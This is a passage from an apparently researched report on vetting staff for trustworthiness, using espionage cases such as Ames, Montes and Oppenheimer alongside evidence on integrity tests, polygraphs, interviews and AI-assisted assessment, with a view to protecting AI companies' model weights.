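Lord Cledwyn pointed out in a Lords debate in Hansard (1982) that British officials had positively vetted Prime three times, and asked how "so totally unstable a character" had got the job and then promotion. Prime's referees didn't know him well, and the vetters missed his admiration for Soviet socialism and his sexual interest in young girls. At his trial he blamed a misplaced idealism about the Soviet Union, made worse by psychological problems. He also took money, though not very much.

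Geoffrey Prime had already left GCHQ when police arrested him in 1982 for assaulting girls. He confessed to spying only after his wife found equipment hidden in their house. Declassified UK reports that the Security Commission, which investigated such failures, called the officials who vetted him "incompetent and inept". If so, better interviews might have uncovered something. The commission recommended a polygraph trial, and the Margaret Thatcher Foundation (2014) lists the cabinet-level papers on a pilot at GCHQ and MI5. Thatcher told MPs that the agencies were strengthening positive vetting as far as was acceptable "in a free and democratic society" (Hansard, 1985).

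### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames joined the CIA full time in 1962 and didn't become a spy until 1985, so examining his values when he joined could not have exposed him as one. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes how the agency assessed him. On his first polygraph, he admitted that he and a friend had once "borrowed" a delivery bicycle while drunk. The examiner thought him friendly and direct, and the background investigation found nothing against him. A psychological assessment in the late 1960s suggested that he was a loner poorly suited to recruiting agents, which was accurate but did not cover his loyalty.

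In 1976 he left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train, and in 1980 he left top-secret communications equipment unsecured in his office. In Mexico City in the early 1980s he was so drunk after a traffic accident that he couldn't recognise the embassy officer sent to help him. He also failed to report his romance there with a Colombian diplomat, who was a paid CIA source.

The CIA held most of this information but rarely combined it. Notes on two drunken Christmas parties went into his security file, where his supervisors apparently never saw them. The medical office gave him one counselling session on his drinking without asking for that file. A routine reinvestigation in February 1983 concluded that he was a social drinker who could become "a bit enthusiastic". That September the agency put him in charge of counterintelligence for its Soviet operations, with access to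 its cases against Soviet intelligence officers worldwide.

In April 1985, Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer with growing debts and a divorce to pay for, sold secrets to the KGB. Over the next nine years he received about $2.5 million. His salary was less than $70,000, but he paid $540,000 in cash for a house. The CIA lost nearly all its active agents in the Soviet Union, according to WETA's *DC's Spy Mailboxes* (2024), and the Soviet authorities executed several of them. Ames passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991. Deseret News' *Warnings on Ames Ignored, Report Says* recounts that investigators later criticised the examiners for passing him despite signs that he was lying about money.

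A vetter with Ames's whole file could have moved him out of Soviet operations in 1983 as a routine personnel decision, without judging his loyalty. It is less clear that the vetter could have identified him from the file as a future spy, since Ames told the committee's chairman that some of his colleagues drank much more than he did.

### Ana Montes

Montes was very difficult to catch because she combined intent and opinions with good behaviour. Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1984, while she was a paralegal at the Justice Department, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). A fellow graduate student, Marta Velazquez, had identified her as a potential recruit. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) writes that the two women travelled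 to Cuba via Madrid and Prague in March 1985, using false passports. Their training included practice polygraphs. Montes joined the Defense Intelligence Agency later that year and rose to become its leading analyst on Cuba.

She had no obvious money trouble and accepted almost no payment. Her brother and sister both worked for the FBI, which made her family ties reassuring. Her agency reinvestigated her in 1991, and she passed a polygraph in 1994. She won awards for her work, including one from the deputy director of central intelligence. After her arrest in September 2001, she told the court that she had followed her conscience rather than the law because she thought American policy towards Cuba was cruel.

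She was open about her anger at US policy in Central America in 1984, and that anger had drawn Cuba's attention to her. A vetter who screened for disagreement with the government alone would have flagged a large part of the country, since polls through most of the 1980s found that more Americans opposed than supported aid to the Nicaraguan rebels. Such screening would also have removed many of the people best able to tell an intelligence agency that its assumptions about Latin America were wrong. Her illegal trip to Cuba was much stronger evidence, but nobody knew about it.

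A colleague reported suspicions about her in 1996. A security officer interviewed her but found nothing he could act on. Four years later, he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent and made the connection to her. The colleague's report helped to catch her, but only after a separate lead about the espionage itself made it useful.

### Snowden, Teixeira and the meaning of "loyal"

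In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, gave journalists a huge collection of documents about electronic surveillance. He had worked for the CIA and held security clearances for years. According to a Wall Street Journal account of a government review, the private firm that reinvestigated him in 2011 didn't verify his explanation of an earlier security violation and got little information from anyone except his mother and girlfriend.

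Better interviews might not have revealed much about Snowden. In 2009 someone using his usual online name argued furiously that people who leaked secrets to newspapers should be shot. If those messages were his, as they seem to be, he could have answered a loyalty test sincerely that year and passed. He later said he took his final job, at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, to collect evidence. By then he had had trusted access for years.

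People still disagree about whether Snowden was disloyal. His defenders say his duty was to the Constitution, and point to two federal appeals courts that found the bulk collection of Americans' phone records unlawful, in 2015 and 2020. His critics say he took far more than he needed to expose that programme, and the House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that most of the documents had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Both claims may well be true. A vetter who asks whether someone is loyal has to say what the job requires loyalty to, because an applicant who puts the law above the employer could be the safest person to hire or could leak secrets as Snowden did. An employer can more easily establish whether that applicant would first use a lawful channel to raise concerns, and whether there is one worth using.

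Teixeira acted much less on principle. He was a 21-year-old airman who looked after computer networks in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He posted classified documents, many about the war in Ukraine, to friends on the chat platform Discord, and seems mainly to have wanted to impress and inform them. In 2024 a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

Jack Teixeira, the Air National Guardsman who leaked classified documents on Discord, had been suspended from school in 2018 after a classmate reported remarks about weapons and racial threats. The local police refused him a firearms permit because of it, but he still received a top-secret clearance in 2021. Granting the clearance despite a teenager's remarks may have been defensible, but his unit's later failure to act was not. Supervisors caught him taking notes on intelligence and looking up material he didn't need, and twice told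 him to stop, but did not remove his access. The air force later disciplined 15 people. In this case, removing access after a recorded breach would have worked better than any judgement about what he believed.

### The 209 people in the PERSEREC database

The best check on such stories is the espionage database kept by PERSEREC, the US defence research centre. Herbig used it to study 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses after 1947, grouped by when they began. Her coders assigned each person a main motive, which was either the only one they found or the strongest of several:

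| Main motive | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Wish to please someone | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Money was the main motive for nearly two-thirds of the people who began spying in the 1980s, many of them young servicemen who were caught quickly. After 1990 that share fell to just over a third, level with divided loyalties. Herbig uses "divided loyalties" to mean commitment to another country or cause, including communism and terrorist groups, so it corresponds roughly to a value. Part of the growth in divided loyalties comes from wider coverage, because the recent cases include more leaks, export violations and unregistered foreign agents. Motives are also hard to establish afterwards,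 because people have reason to describe their own generously.

Only five of the 209 people in the table acted mainly because someone coerced them, all of them before 1980. Blackmail has hardly figured in known American espionage since then, though the government cited the risk of it for decades to justify dismissing gay officials.

Of the 209, 138 held a security clearance when they began, so about two-thirds had already passed the government's main check. That doesn't show when they first thought of spying. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people convicted of removing defence secrets or other defence property. It found that nine had chosen a career or job in order to steal, and found no evidence of this for the other 74. Nine may overstate the number of planted spies, because the study's example of such planning is refusing a promotion to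 keep one's access, which someone could decide to do after being hired. It may also be too low, because the study relied on public sources and a convicted spy has little reason to volunteer that he had planned it all along.

If these proportions are roughly right, even a perfect test of intentions on the first day would miss most of the harm. Heuer gives the best argument for looking at lasting character instead. He thought that many cleared people have an opportunity and a personal motive to betray secrets, and that moral values, loyalty and fear of getting caught hold nearly all of them back. But if nearly everyone has those restraints, a vetter has to find the few whose restraints will give way under stress that hasn't happened yet.

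Jaros and colleagues also compared what the 83 had done before arrest with the US adjudicative guidelines. All 83 matched at least one guideline, but the most common matches were breaking rules on protected information and breaking written promises to the employer, and by then the person had usually committed the crime. Only 21 matched the guideline on allegiance. The same number matched the one on finances, although money was the most common motive. The researchers put this down to greed rather than debt.

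Events at work and remarks to other people looked more useful. For 20 of the 83, a setback such as a demotion or a lost clearance contributed to their decision. Twenty-one told a friend, colleague or relative what they were doing. In 32 cases somebody noticed worrying behaviour, and in 23 of those somebody reported it. An employer could respond to these things, and after a demotion it could treat the person decently as well as watch them.

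Neither study has a comparison group of cleared people who never betrayed anything, so neither can show how well any of these signs predicts betrayal. If three million people held clearances in an average year, the 138 cleared offenders work out at two a year, or one for every 1.5 million cleared people. Herbig found reports of debt trouble for about a third of her 209 offenders. If a fifth of all cleared people have such trouble, their yearly chance of becoming a known spy is still only about one in 900,000. Counting undetected spies would raise both figures, but even if the authorities caught only one in ten, the chance for someone with debt trouble would be about one in 90,000.

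### Oppenheimer's hearing

While Fuchs and Hall worked undisturbed at Los Alamos, army security officers were following its director, Robert Oppenheimer, and listening to his phone calls. Oppenheimer's wife, brother and former fiancée had all belonged to the Communist Party, and he had given money to causes the party supported. Some historians think he was a member himself in all but name until the early 1940s. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, considered Oppenheimer essential, so he ordered his clearance in 1943 anyway.

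The most damaging item in Oppenheimer's record was a lie he told an army officer about a conversation with a friend. Early in 1943 the friend, Haakon Chevalier, who taught French at Berkeley, mentioned that an acquaintance could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months to report the conversation, and when he did, he concealed Chevalier's name and described approaches to three people. The Atomic Energy Commission knew this in 1947, when it reviewed his file and let him keep his clearance.

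The changes by 1953 were mostly political. Oppenheimer had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb and had made an enemy of Lewis Strauss, the commission's new chairman. In November a former congressional aide, William Borden, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets while they investigated. In December the commission sent Oppenheimer a letter with 24 allegations. Nearly all concerned communist associations and the Chevalier affair, but the last concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

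A three-man board heard the case in secret in April and May 1954. Its members had spent a week beforehand reading FBI files with the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb. Oppenheimer's lawyer had no clearance, couldn't read those files, and sometimes had to leave the room. The FBI was also recording Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passing on what it heard. Robb questioned him about decade-old conversations using transcripts Oppenheimer hadn't seen. When asked why he had invented the story about Chevalier, Oppenheimer said he had been an idiot.

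The board unanimously found that Oppenheimer was loyal and added that he had been unusually discreet with secrets. It then voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority cited disregard for the security system, susceptibility to influence, a lack of candour, and "disturbing" conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The dissenter, Ward Evans, pointed out that the government had cleared him in 1947 on largely the same facts.

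In June the commission voted four to one against Oppenheimer. Its majority opinion left out the hydrogen bomb dispute and rested on "fundamental defects in his character" and on his associations. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, went further and found Oppenheimer disloyal, arguing that loyalty included strict obedience to security rules. The decision came a day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire. The physicist Isidor Rabi had told the board that if the commission didn't want Oppenheimer's advice, it could stop asking for it. That would have protected the same secrets and spared him the public judgement on his character.

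Oppenheimer had lied to a security officer about an approach on behalf of a foreign power, and a careful adjudicator might have restricted his access in 1943 for that conduct. But by 1954 the lie was eleven years old, he had admitted it, and nobody had shown that he had leaked anything. Notes from Soviet intelligence archives, published in 2009, indicate that Soviet officers tried to recruit him and failed. The finding about his character let officials who disliked his advice remove him without proving any recent misconduct.

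In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, US energy secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance. She found that the Atomic Energy Commission had broken its own rules and that its leaders had been more interested in discrediting him than in protecting secrets. She did not decide whether he should have kept his clearance.

### Qian Xuesen and the cost of a wrong refusal

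Qian Xuesen, who came from China to study in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the US air force on rockets. In 1950, soon after he applied for American citizenship, the army revoked his clearance. The FBI believed that he had joined a communist group in Pasadena in the late 1930s. He admitted knowing its members socially but denied joining, and the evidence was never conclusive.

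Unable to do his work, Qian decided to go back to China. Customs officers seized his papers, and immigration officials held him for two weeks. The government then ordered him deported but also forbade him to leave, because it considered his knowledge too valuable. He spent five years under these restrictions before the United States let him go in 1955, during negotiations over Americans held in China. He went on to lead China's missile programme, which tested a nuclear-armed missile in 1966 and launched a satellite in 1970. Dan Kimball, a former navy secretary who had known him, called his treatment the stupidest thing the country had ever done.

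Qian might have left anyway, since he had an elderly father in China. Soviet engineers also gave the Chinese missile programme a great deal of help in its early years. If he had been a committed communist all along, the army would have been right to keep him from its secrets. But by driving him out, officials ensured that the United States lost his expertise, when he might never have been a threat.

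The earlier arithmetic assumed that wrongly excluding a sound person has a limited cost, perhaps a million dollars. Qian's case suggests that the harm can be enormous for a few exceptional people, because they take their knowledge to a rival. An AI company that dismisses a leading researcher over a vague doubt can't take back what the researcher knows.

### Wen Ho Lee and the China Initiative

In the late 1990s American investigators believed that China had obtained details of the W88, a modern US warhead. They focused early on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, and several officials involved later said his ethnicity had been a factor. The laboratory dismissed him in March 1999. That December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. In September 2000 he pleaded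 guilty to one count of mishandling defence information, and Judge James Parker apologised to him from the bench. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid him about $1.6 million to settle a privacy suit.

Lee had copied a large quantity of nuclear weapons code onto portable tapes, some of which investigators never recovered, and that alone would have justified removing his access. But the investigators had started from a suspicion about who he was and found this serious breach of the rules only afterwards. Better computer monitoring at the laboratory could have caught the copying years earlier, whoever was doing it.

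The Justice Department repeated part of the mistake on a larger scale. It began the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage, and prosecutors increasingly charged academics with failing to disclose Chinese funding or posts. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases by late 2021. Only about a quarter included an economic espionage charge, and nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors dropped their case against the MIT engineer Gang Chen, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. Prosecutors also won convictions in some serious cases, including that of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to obtain aircraft engine secrets. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Its head of national security, Matthew Olsen, said he had found no bias in the prosecutors' decisions, but that grouping the cases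 under that name had contributed to a harmful perception of bias.

The initiative prosecuted people rather than vetting them, but scientists of Chinese descent reacted as if their origin were under suspicion. In a survey of about 1,300 US-based academics of Chinese descent, published in 2023 by Yu Xie and colleagues, 72% said they didn't feel safe as researchers in the United States, and 61% had thought about leaving. The sample wasn't random, and most people who think about leaving stay. The researchers also found that the number of Chinese-born scientists leaving the United States rose sharply after 2018, though the pandemic and better offers in China probably explain some of that.

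## How well interviews, integrity tests and polygraphs predict misconduct

Ordinary misconduct, unlike espionage, is common enough that researchers can properly compare offenders with other staff. A psychologist can test a few thousand shop workers, wait a year, and compare the scores of those who stole or skipped work with everyone else's. The correlation between scores and later behaviour is called the test's predictive validity.

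The best studies test applicants and then follow those who are hired. Many researchers instead test current staff and measure their misconduct at the same time, which is cheaper. Current staff have less reason to lie than applicants do, because no job offer depends on their answers.

Published validities are usually higher than the correlations researchers actually observed, because of two corrections. Measures of misconduct are patchy, which weakens any correlation with them. The people studied also tend to have more similar scores than the original applicants, because the employer has already turned some applicants away. Let r be the observed correlation, k the reliability of the misconduct measure (how closely two measurements of the same people would agree), and u the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread in the group studied. Then

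$$r_1 = \frac{r}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{u\,r_1}{\sqrt{1+(u^2-1)\,r_1^2}}$$

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992), in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, used average values of 0.69 for k and about 1.23 for u, which raise an observed correlation of 0.20 to 0.24 after the first correction and 0.29 after the second. Both corrections are legitimate in principle, but the corrected correlation depends heavily on where the researchers get k and u.

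### What a correlation of 0.3 means for hiring

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them would commit some ordinary misconduct if hired. If test scores and the tendency to misbehave both follow bell curves, the results look like this:

| Correlation | Offenders among the 100 worst scorers | Misconduct rate if the employer hires the other 900 | Misconduct rate if it hires only the 100 best scorers |
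|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.15 | 15 | 9.4% | 5.9% |
| 0.3 | 22 | 8.7% | 3.0% |
| 0.42 | 28 | 8.0% | 1.4% |

At a validity of 0.3, rejecting the worst scorers turns away 78 people who would have behaved well and barely reduces misconduct among those hired. But the same test is quite useful to an employer with ten applicants for every job, which has to reject most of them anyway and will reject fewer good ones if it uses a valid test. Ones and colleagues make this argument against critics who complain about false positives, because the complaint assumes that the employer would otherwise hire everyone.

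This argument is good for a supermarket but weaker for an AI company, which has to choose people mainly for their ability. Ones and colleagues cite studies in which integrity scores had almost no correlation with mental ability, so the 100 people with the best scores would probably be no better at engineering than the other 900.

The results are worse for rare harm. Under the bell-curve assumption, the hypothetical test in the earlier 3,000-person example would need a correlation of nearly 0.6 to catch 80% of harmful people while flagging about a tenth of the staff. With a correlation of 0.3, it would catch about 39%, or about one of the three harmful employees.

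### Integrity tests and the argument over them

Employers have used written integrity tests for decades, mostly in shops. Overt tests include direct questions about what applicants think of theft, and sometimes about what they have stolen. Personality-based tests use less obvious questions, meant to measure traits such as dependability.

Ones and colleagues combined 665 correlations, covering more than 576,000 data points, in work they reported to PERSEREC in 1992 and published the next year as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues applied stricter rules for including studies in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (2012), kept 104 studies and got much lower validity estimates.

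| Outcome | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct, all measures | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Misconduct that people admitted | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Misconduct from other sources | 0.32 | 0.15 in employee records, 0.11 in other people's reports |
| Job performance | 0.34 | 0.15 |

These are corrected figures, although Van Iddekinge and colleagues corrected only for the unreliability of the outcome measure. In both studies, the tests predicted misconduct that people admitted much better than misconduct that others noticed. This is partly because employers don't catch most thieves, so their records understate how well a test predicts theft. But someone who is frank on the test will also be frank in the follow-up survey, which raises the correlation without making the test any better at predicting misconduct. In one group of studies, Ones and colleagues obtained a correlation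 of 0.99 between overt tests and employees' own admissions, which is so high that the test and the survey are practically the same questionnaire.

The best single figure from Ones and colleagues is probably 0.39, for overt tests given to applicants and compared with later misconduct known from sources other than the applicants' own reports. For theft alone it was 0.13. They calculated that correcting for even very unreliable theft records would raise this only to 0.20.

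Much of the disagreement concerned who had supplied the data. Only 247 of the 665 correlations came from published studies or reviews, and test publishers had provided many of the others. Ones and colleagues found practically no difference between published and unpublished results. Van Iddekinge and colleagues compared studies by who wrote them, and found that the tests predicted job performance with a validity of 0.27 in test publishers' studies and 0.12 in others.

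Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012) replied in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* that the new analysis used a partial database, included scales that weren't integrity tests, and couldn't establish bias by comparing authors. The test publishers, in Harris, Jones and colleagues' *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (2012), took the new results as confirmation that the tests are meaningfully related to misconduct. Van Iddekinge and colleagues then reviewed the older studies they could obtain and reported in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% met their standards. Some of the excluded studies compared integrity tests with polygraph results and gave validities as high as 0.80.

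Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to reconcile the two meta-analyses but couldn't. They thought that neither the rules for including studies nor the statistical corrections were likely to explain the gap, and neither team had documented its figures well enough for anyone to identify the cause.

Ten years later, researchers challenged the corrections. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier researchers had calculated the correction for restricted range from studies of applicants, where it can be large, and then applied it to studies of current staff, where it is usually small. About 80% of studies were of current staff. Sackett and colleagues' 2022 revision lowered the estimated validity of integrity tests for job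 performance from 0.41 to 0.31. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputes the advice to leave out the correction in studies of current staff. Even if the revised average is right, validity varies so much between studies that one employer in ten could expect less than 0.05.

Integrity tests predict ordinary misconduct to some extent. Their scores probably have a correlation of between 0.1 and 0.4 with misconduct that someone other than the applicant can confirm, and an AI company would be unwise to assume the upper end of that range.

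### Polygraphs

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner uses changes in them to judge whether the person is lying. The National Research Council concluded in 2003 that polygraph tests detect lies about a known event at rates well above chance, though well below perfection. For example, if a document is missing, the examiner can ask whether someone took it home yesterday, and both of them understand what would make the answer true or false.

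In polygraph screening, the examiner has no specific incident to ask about. A typical question is whether the person has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An honest employee who once talked too freely about work at dinner may not know whether that counts, and may react as if lying when they answer no. Screening applicants is harder still, because the examiner has to infer future spying from past behaviour such as drug use.

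The evidence for screening was very thin. All 57 studies that the National Research Council used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, and only four of them simulated screening. It found one field study of real screening, which had flaws and suggested lower accuracy. For the sake of argument, the National Research Council then assumed a better polygraph than the research supported, with an accuracy index of 0.90. This means that a randomly chosen liar would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person nine times in ten. It worked out what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, ten of them spies:

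| How the agency sets the threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| To spare loyal staff | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

Doctors face the same problem when they screen for a rare disease, but they usually have a more accurate second test for people who test positive. Polygraph examiners have no such test, so the National Research Council advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate, if they used the test at all.

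Real spies can also prepare for the test. People can deliberately alter every response a polygraph measures, and laboratory studies suggest that some can fool an examiner this way. Ana Montes practised before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, and she passed her polygraph. The National Research Council cited evidence that truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already suspect them. An engineer with relatives in China could fit both descriptions.

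Polygraphs can be useful to an agency because many examinees believe the machine works and admit things they would otherwise have hidden. But these admissions come from people who fear the machine, and a trained agent has less reason to fear it.

The Department of Energy ended general polygraph screening on 30 October 2006, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007). It stopped testing applicants and tested employees only when it had a specific reason. Intelligence agencies still screen with polygraphs, but most private employers in the United States are not allowed to, so polygraph screening is generally not an option for an AI company there.

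### Personality tests and faking

Vetting for character makes sense only if character lasts, and there is decent evidence that it does. *Clusters of general counterproductive behavior and associated personality profiles* (2026), a synthesis of earlier meta-analyses, treats aggression, theft and dishonesty as having a "substantial dispositional basis", at work and elsewhere. In 2007 Christopher Berry, Deniz Ones and Paul Sackett found a correlation of about −0.4 between conscientiousness and misconduct against an employer, though the misconduct was mostly self-reported.

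The "dark" traits are narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues found in 2012 that narcissism had a correlation of about 0.4 with misconduct at work and psychopathy less than 0.1. Roth and Klehe (2025), in *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, later combined 166 samples with 49,350 people and linked psychopathic traits to more misconduct and worse performance, as Hedrih (2026) reported in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*. Screening for callousness might well keep out some unpleasant colleagues, but it would help less against someone like Montes, who spied out of conviction.

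Companies that sell tests still do some of this research. In *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors*, Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues (2026) studied misconduct using two inventories from Hogan Assessment Systems, which employed three of the four researchers.

Applicants can tell what a personality test is meant to measure. In 2006 Scott Birkeland and colleagues found that job applicants scored almost half a standard deviation higher on conscientiousness than non-applicants. Defenders of the tests reply that if everyone exaggerates by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. Ones and colleagues make a similar argument, noting that integrity tests still predicted behaviour in studies of real applicants. But a newer paper by Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*,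 found that personality tests were consistently less valid when the results mattered to the people taking them, including in matched samples.

Both sides are arguing about the average applicant. A test can be useful for screening shop workers in general and still fail completely on an applicant who has studied the answers.

### Asking people what they value

Questionnaires about personal values come closest to measuring what vetters want to know. Psychologists commonly use Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes power, benevolence, security and tradition. In 2003 Anat Bardi and Schwartz compared people's values with how often they behaved in ways that expressed them. Tradition and stimulation were strongly linked to behaviour, but security, conformity and benevolence, which a vetter would care about most, were only marginally linked to it.

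Bardi and Schwartz suggested that social pressure makes people behave alike, whatever they privately value. Nearly everyone follows office rules and helps colleagues, so their values make little visible difference. If so, values should matter more when that pressure is absent, for example when somebody is alone with the model weights and sure that nobody will find out. This is a reasonable argument for caring about values, but a questionnaire would have to measure them accurately, and no study has observed people in that situation.

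Employers more often ask whether an applicant shares the organisation's values. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that this kind of fit had a correlation of 0.15 with job performance and 0.24 with staying in the job. A company that hires for fit can therefore expect its staff to stay a little longer, but neither correlation is about honesty.

### Structured interviews and "culture fit"

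In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores each answer against a written standard. An unstructured interview is closer to a conversation. Sackett and colleagues estimated that structured interviews had a validity of 0.42 for predicting job performance, the highest of any method they reviewed, while unstructured interviews had a validity of 0.19. The gap in average scores between Black and white applicants was also larger in unstructured interviews.

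The validity of structured interviews also varies widely. It falls below 0.18 in about a tenth of settings, perhaps because some employers prepare their questions more carefully than others. Interviewers can also structure questions about past behaviour much more easily than questions about belief. They can rank answers to "Tell me about a time you found a mistake that nobody else had noticed", but it is harder to write a scoring guide for whether somebody really cares about the mission.

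Interviewers who judge fit by intuition tend to choose people like themselves. The sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for elite law firms, banks and consultancies, and reported in 2012 that more than half ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion at the interview stage. They often judged it by shared hobbies, background and style. A company that relies on such interviews gets staff with similar outlooks, which can weaken a two-person rule.

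Interviewers also trust their impressions too much. In experiments that Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson published in 2013, students interviewed other students and then predicted their grades. Their predictions were less accurate for students they had interviewed than for students they knew only from background facts and past grades. In some interviews, the interviewee used a random rule to choose between answering yes and no. The interviewers didn't notice and still felt they had learned something.

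Interviewers are unlikely to spot a liar. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review of lie-detection experiments found that people told truth from lies 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A values interview such as Anthropic's culture interview may have other merits, but an interviewer's sense that an applicant is sincere is very weak evidence that they are.

### AI coaching and AI interviewers

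Anyone can now get good coaching from a chatbot, where it used to require a friend in the industry or an intelligence service. Jane Phillips and Chet Robie reported in 2024 that GPT-4, now an old model, could outdo most students at faking a good result on a personality questionnaire. In a 2025 experiment by Damian Canagasuriam and Eden-Raye Lukacik, 245 people recorded answers to interview questions, some with help from ChatGPT. Raters gave the people who used ChatGPT considerably higher marks for performance and content, but thought them less honest. That is mildly encouraging, though these were volunteers reading or adapting a script, not people who had rehearsed for weeks.

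Employers have also begun to use AI to interview applicants. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, in which human recruiters made all the decisions. They reported in 2025 that recruiters made 12% more job offers after interviews by an AI voice agent than after interviews by people, and that new staff interviewed by the AI were 17% more likely to stay for 30 days. An AI interviewer can ask everyone the same questions without getting tired, so it may be a cheap way to get some of the benefits of structured interviews.

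Nobody has shown that AI-based assessment can judge loyalty. Sackett and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was not yet enough validity data to compare AI-based methods with the older ones. Jonas Goergen and colleagues found in 2025 that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they believe an AI is assessing them.

### Do clearance adjudicators agree with one another?

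A vetting decision can't be accurate if it depends on who reads the file. In *Adjudicative Guidelines and Investigative Standards in the Department of Defense*, Carney and Marshall-Mies (2000) gave 14 senior adjudicators and an administrative judge 13 difficult cases, one for each US guideline. Each person independently recommended granting or denying access. On average, 81% agreed with the majority.

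That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because with only two possible answers the majority always has at least half the votes. If fifteen people voted by tossing coins, the majority would average about 60%. On the published figures, any two of these adjudicators would have agreed on a case a little under three-quarters of the time. The cases were deliberately hard, so agreement is presumably higher on everyday files.

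Agreement with the real decisions was lower. The department had already ruled on nine of the cases, and on average only 62% of the participants agreed with its decision. Two cases account for most of the shortfall. One concerned a person who had stated a preference for a foreign country but had done none of the things that the guidelines list as evidence of it. In that case, 87% of the workshop participants would have refused access, but the department had granted it. A single case is weak evidence of how the experts and the department differ over beliefs that a person hasn't acted on.

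All 15 worked from identical files, so the study can't show how much investigators differ in what they put in a file. GAO's *DOD Personnel* found in 2001 that Defense Department adjudicators didn't consistently document the serious problems in the files they had, and that the department hadn't required them to take its training. RAND examined whether adjudicators treat racial groups differently but couldn't tell, because it lacked the necessary racial data. It named affinity bias, the habit of favouring people like oneself, as one way race could affect decisions.

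### From stealing stock to stealing model weights

Nearly all the evidence on these methods concerns everyday misconduct in ordinary jobs. Of the 665 correlations that Ones and colleagues collected, 503 came from service industries, mostly shops. The misconduct included absence, lateness, drug use and petty theft. No study in this literature measures how well a test predicts rare, deliberate betrayal by capable people, which an AI company most needs to know.

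Betrayal might be an extreme form of the ordinary misconduct these tests predict, and some cases fit that view. Aldrich Ames drank and lost classified papers, and Jack Teixeira ignored warnings, so a test that predicts carelessness about rules might have flagged either of them. If the two were related in this way, even a correlation of 0.3 would be useful to a company that could hire only the top scorers.

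The validity of overt integrity tests was 0.39 for misconduct in general but 0.13 for theft, which is more deliberate and better hidden than misconduct such as lateness. Ones and colleagues concluded that the tests mainly measure general conscientiousness. A good spy may therefore score very well, unlike a disorganised employee. Montes was a hard-working analyst who won awards, and she needed the same self-discipline to deceive her employer for 16 years.

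A government could in principle test directly whether vetting predicts betrayal. The PERSEREC database contains about one known offender a year for every 1.5 million people with clearances. At that rate, the government would have to test three million people, give clearances even to those who failed, and follow them all for 15 years to observe about 30 betrayals.

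## Experiments on whether honest people can be selected and stay honest

Researchers can test honesty by giving a few hundred people the chance to cheat for small amounts of money and seeing whether they do, rather than asking them how honest they are. Economists have used such experiments to test whether honest people favour some jobs over others. Psychologists have studied whether decent people still behave decently when they are in a hurry, under orders or in charge.

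### Rolling dice in private

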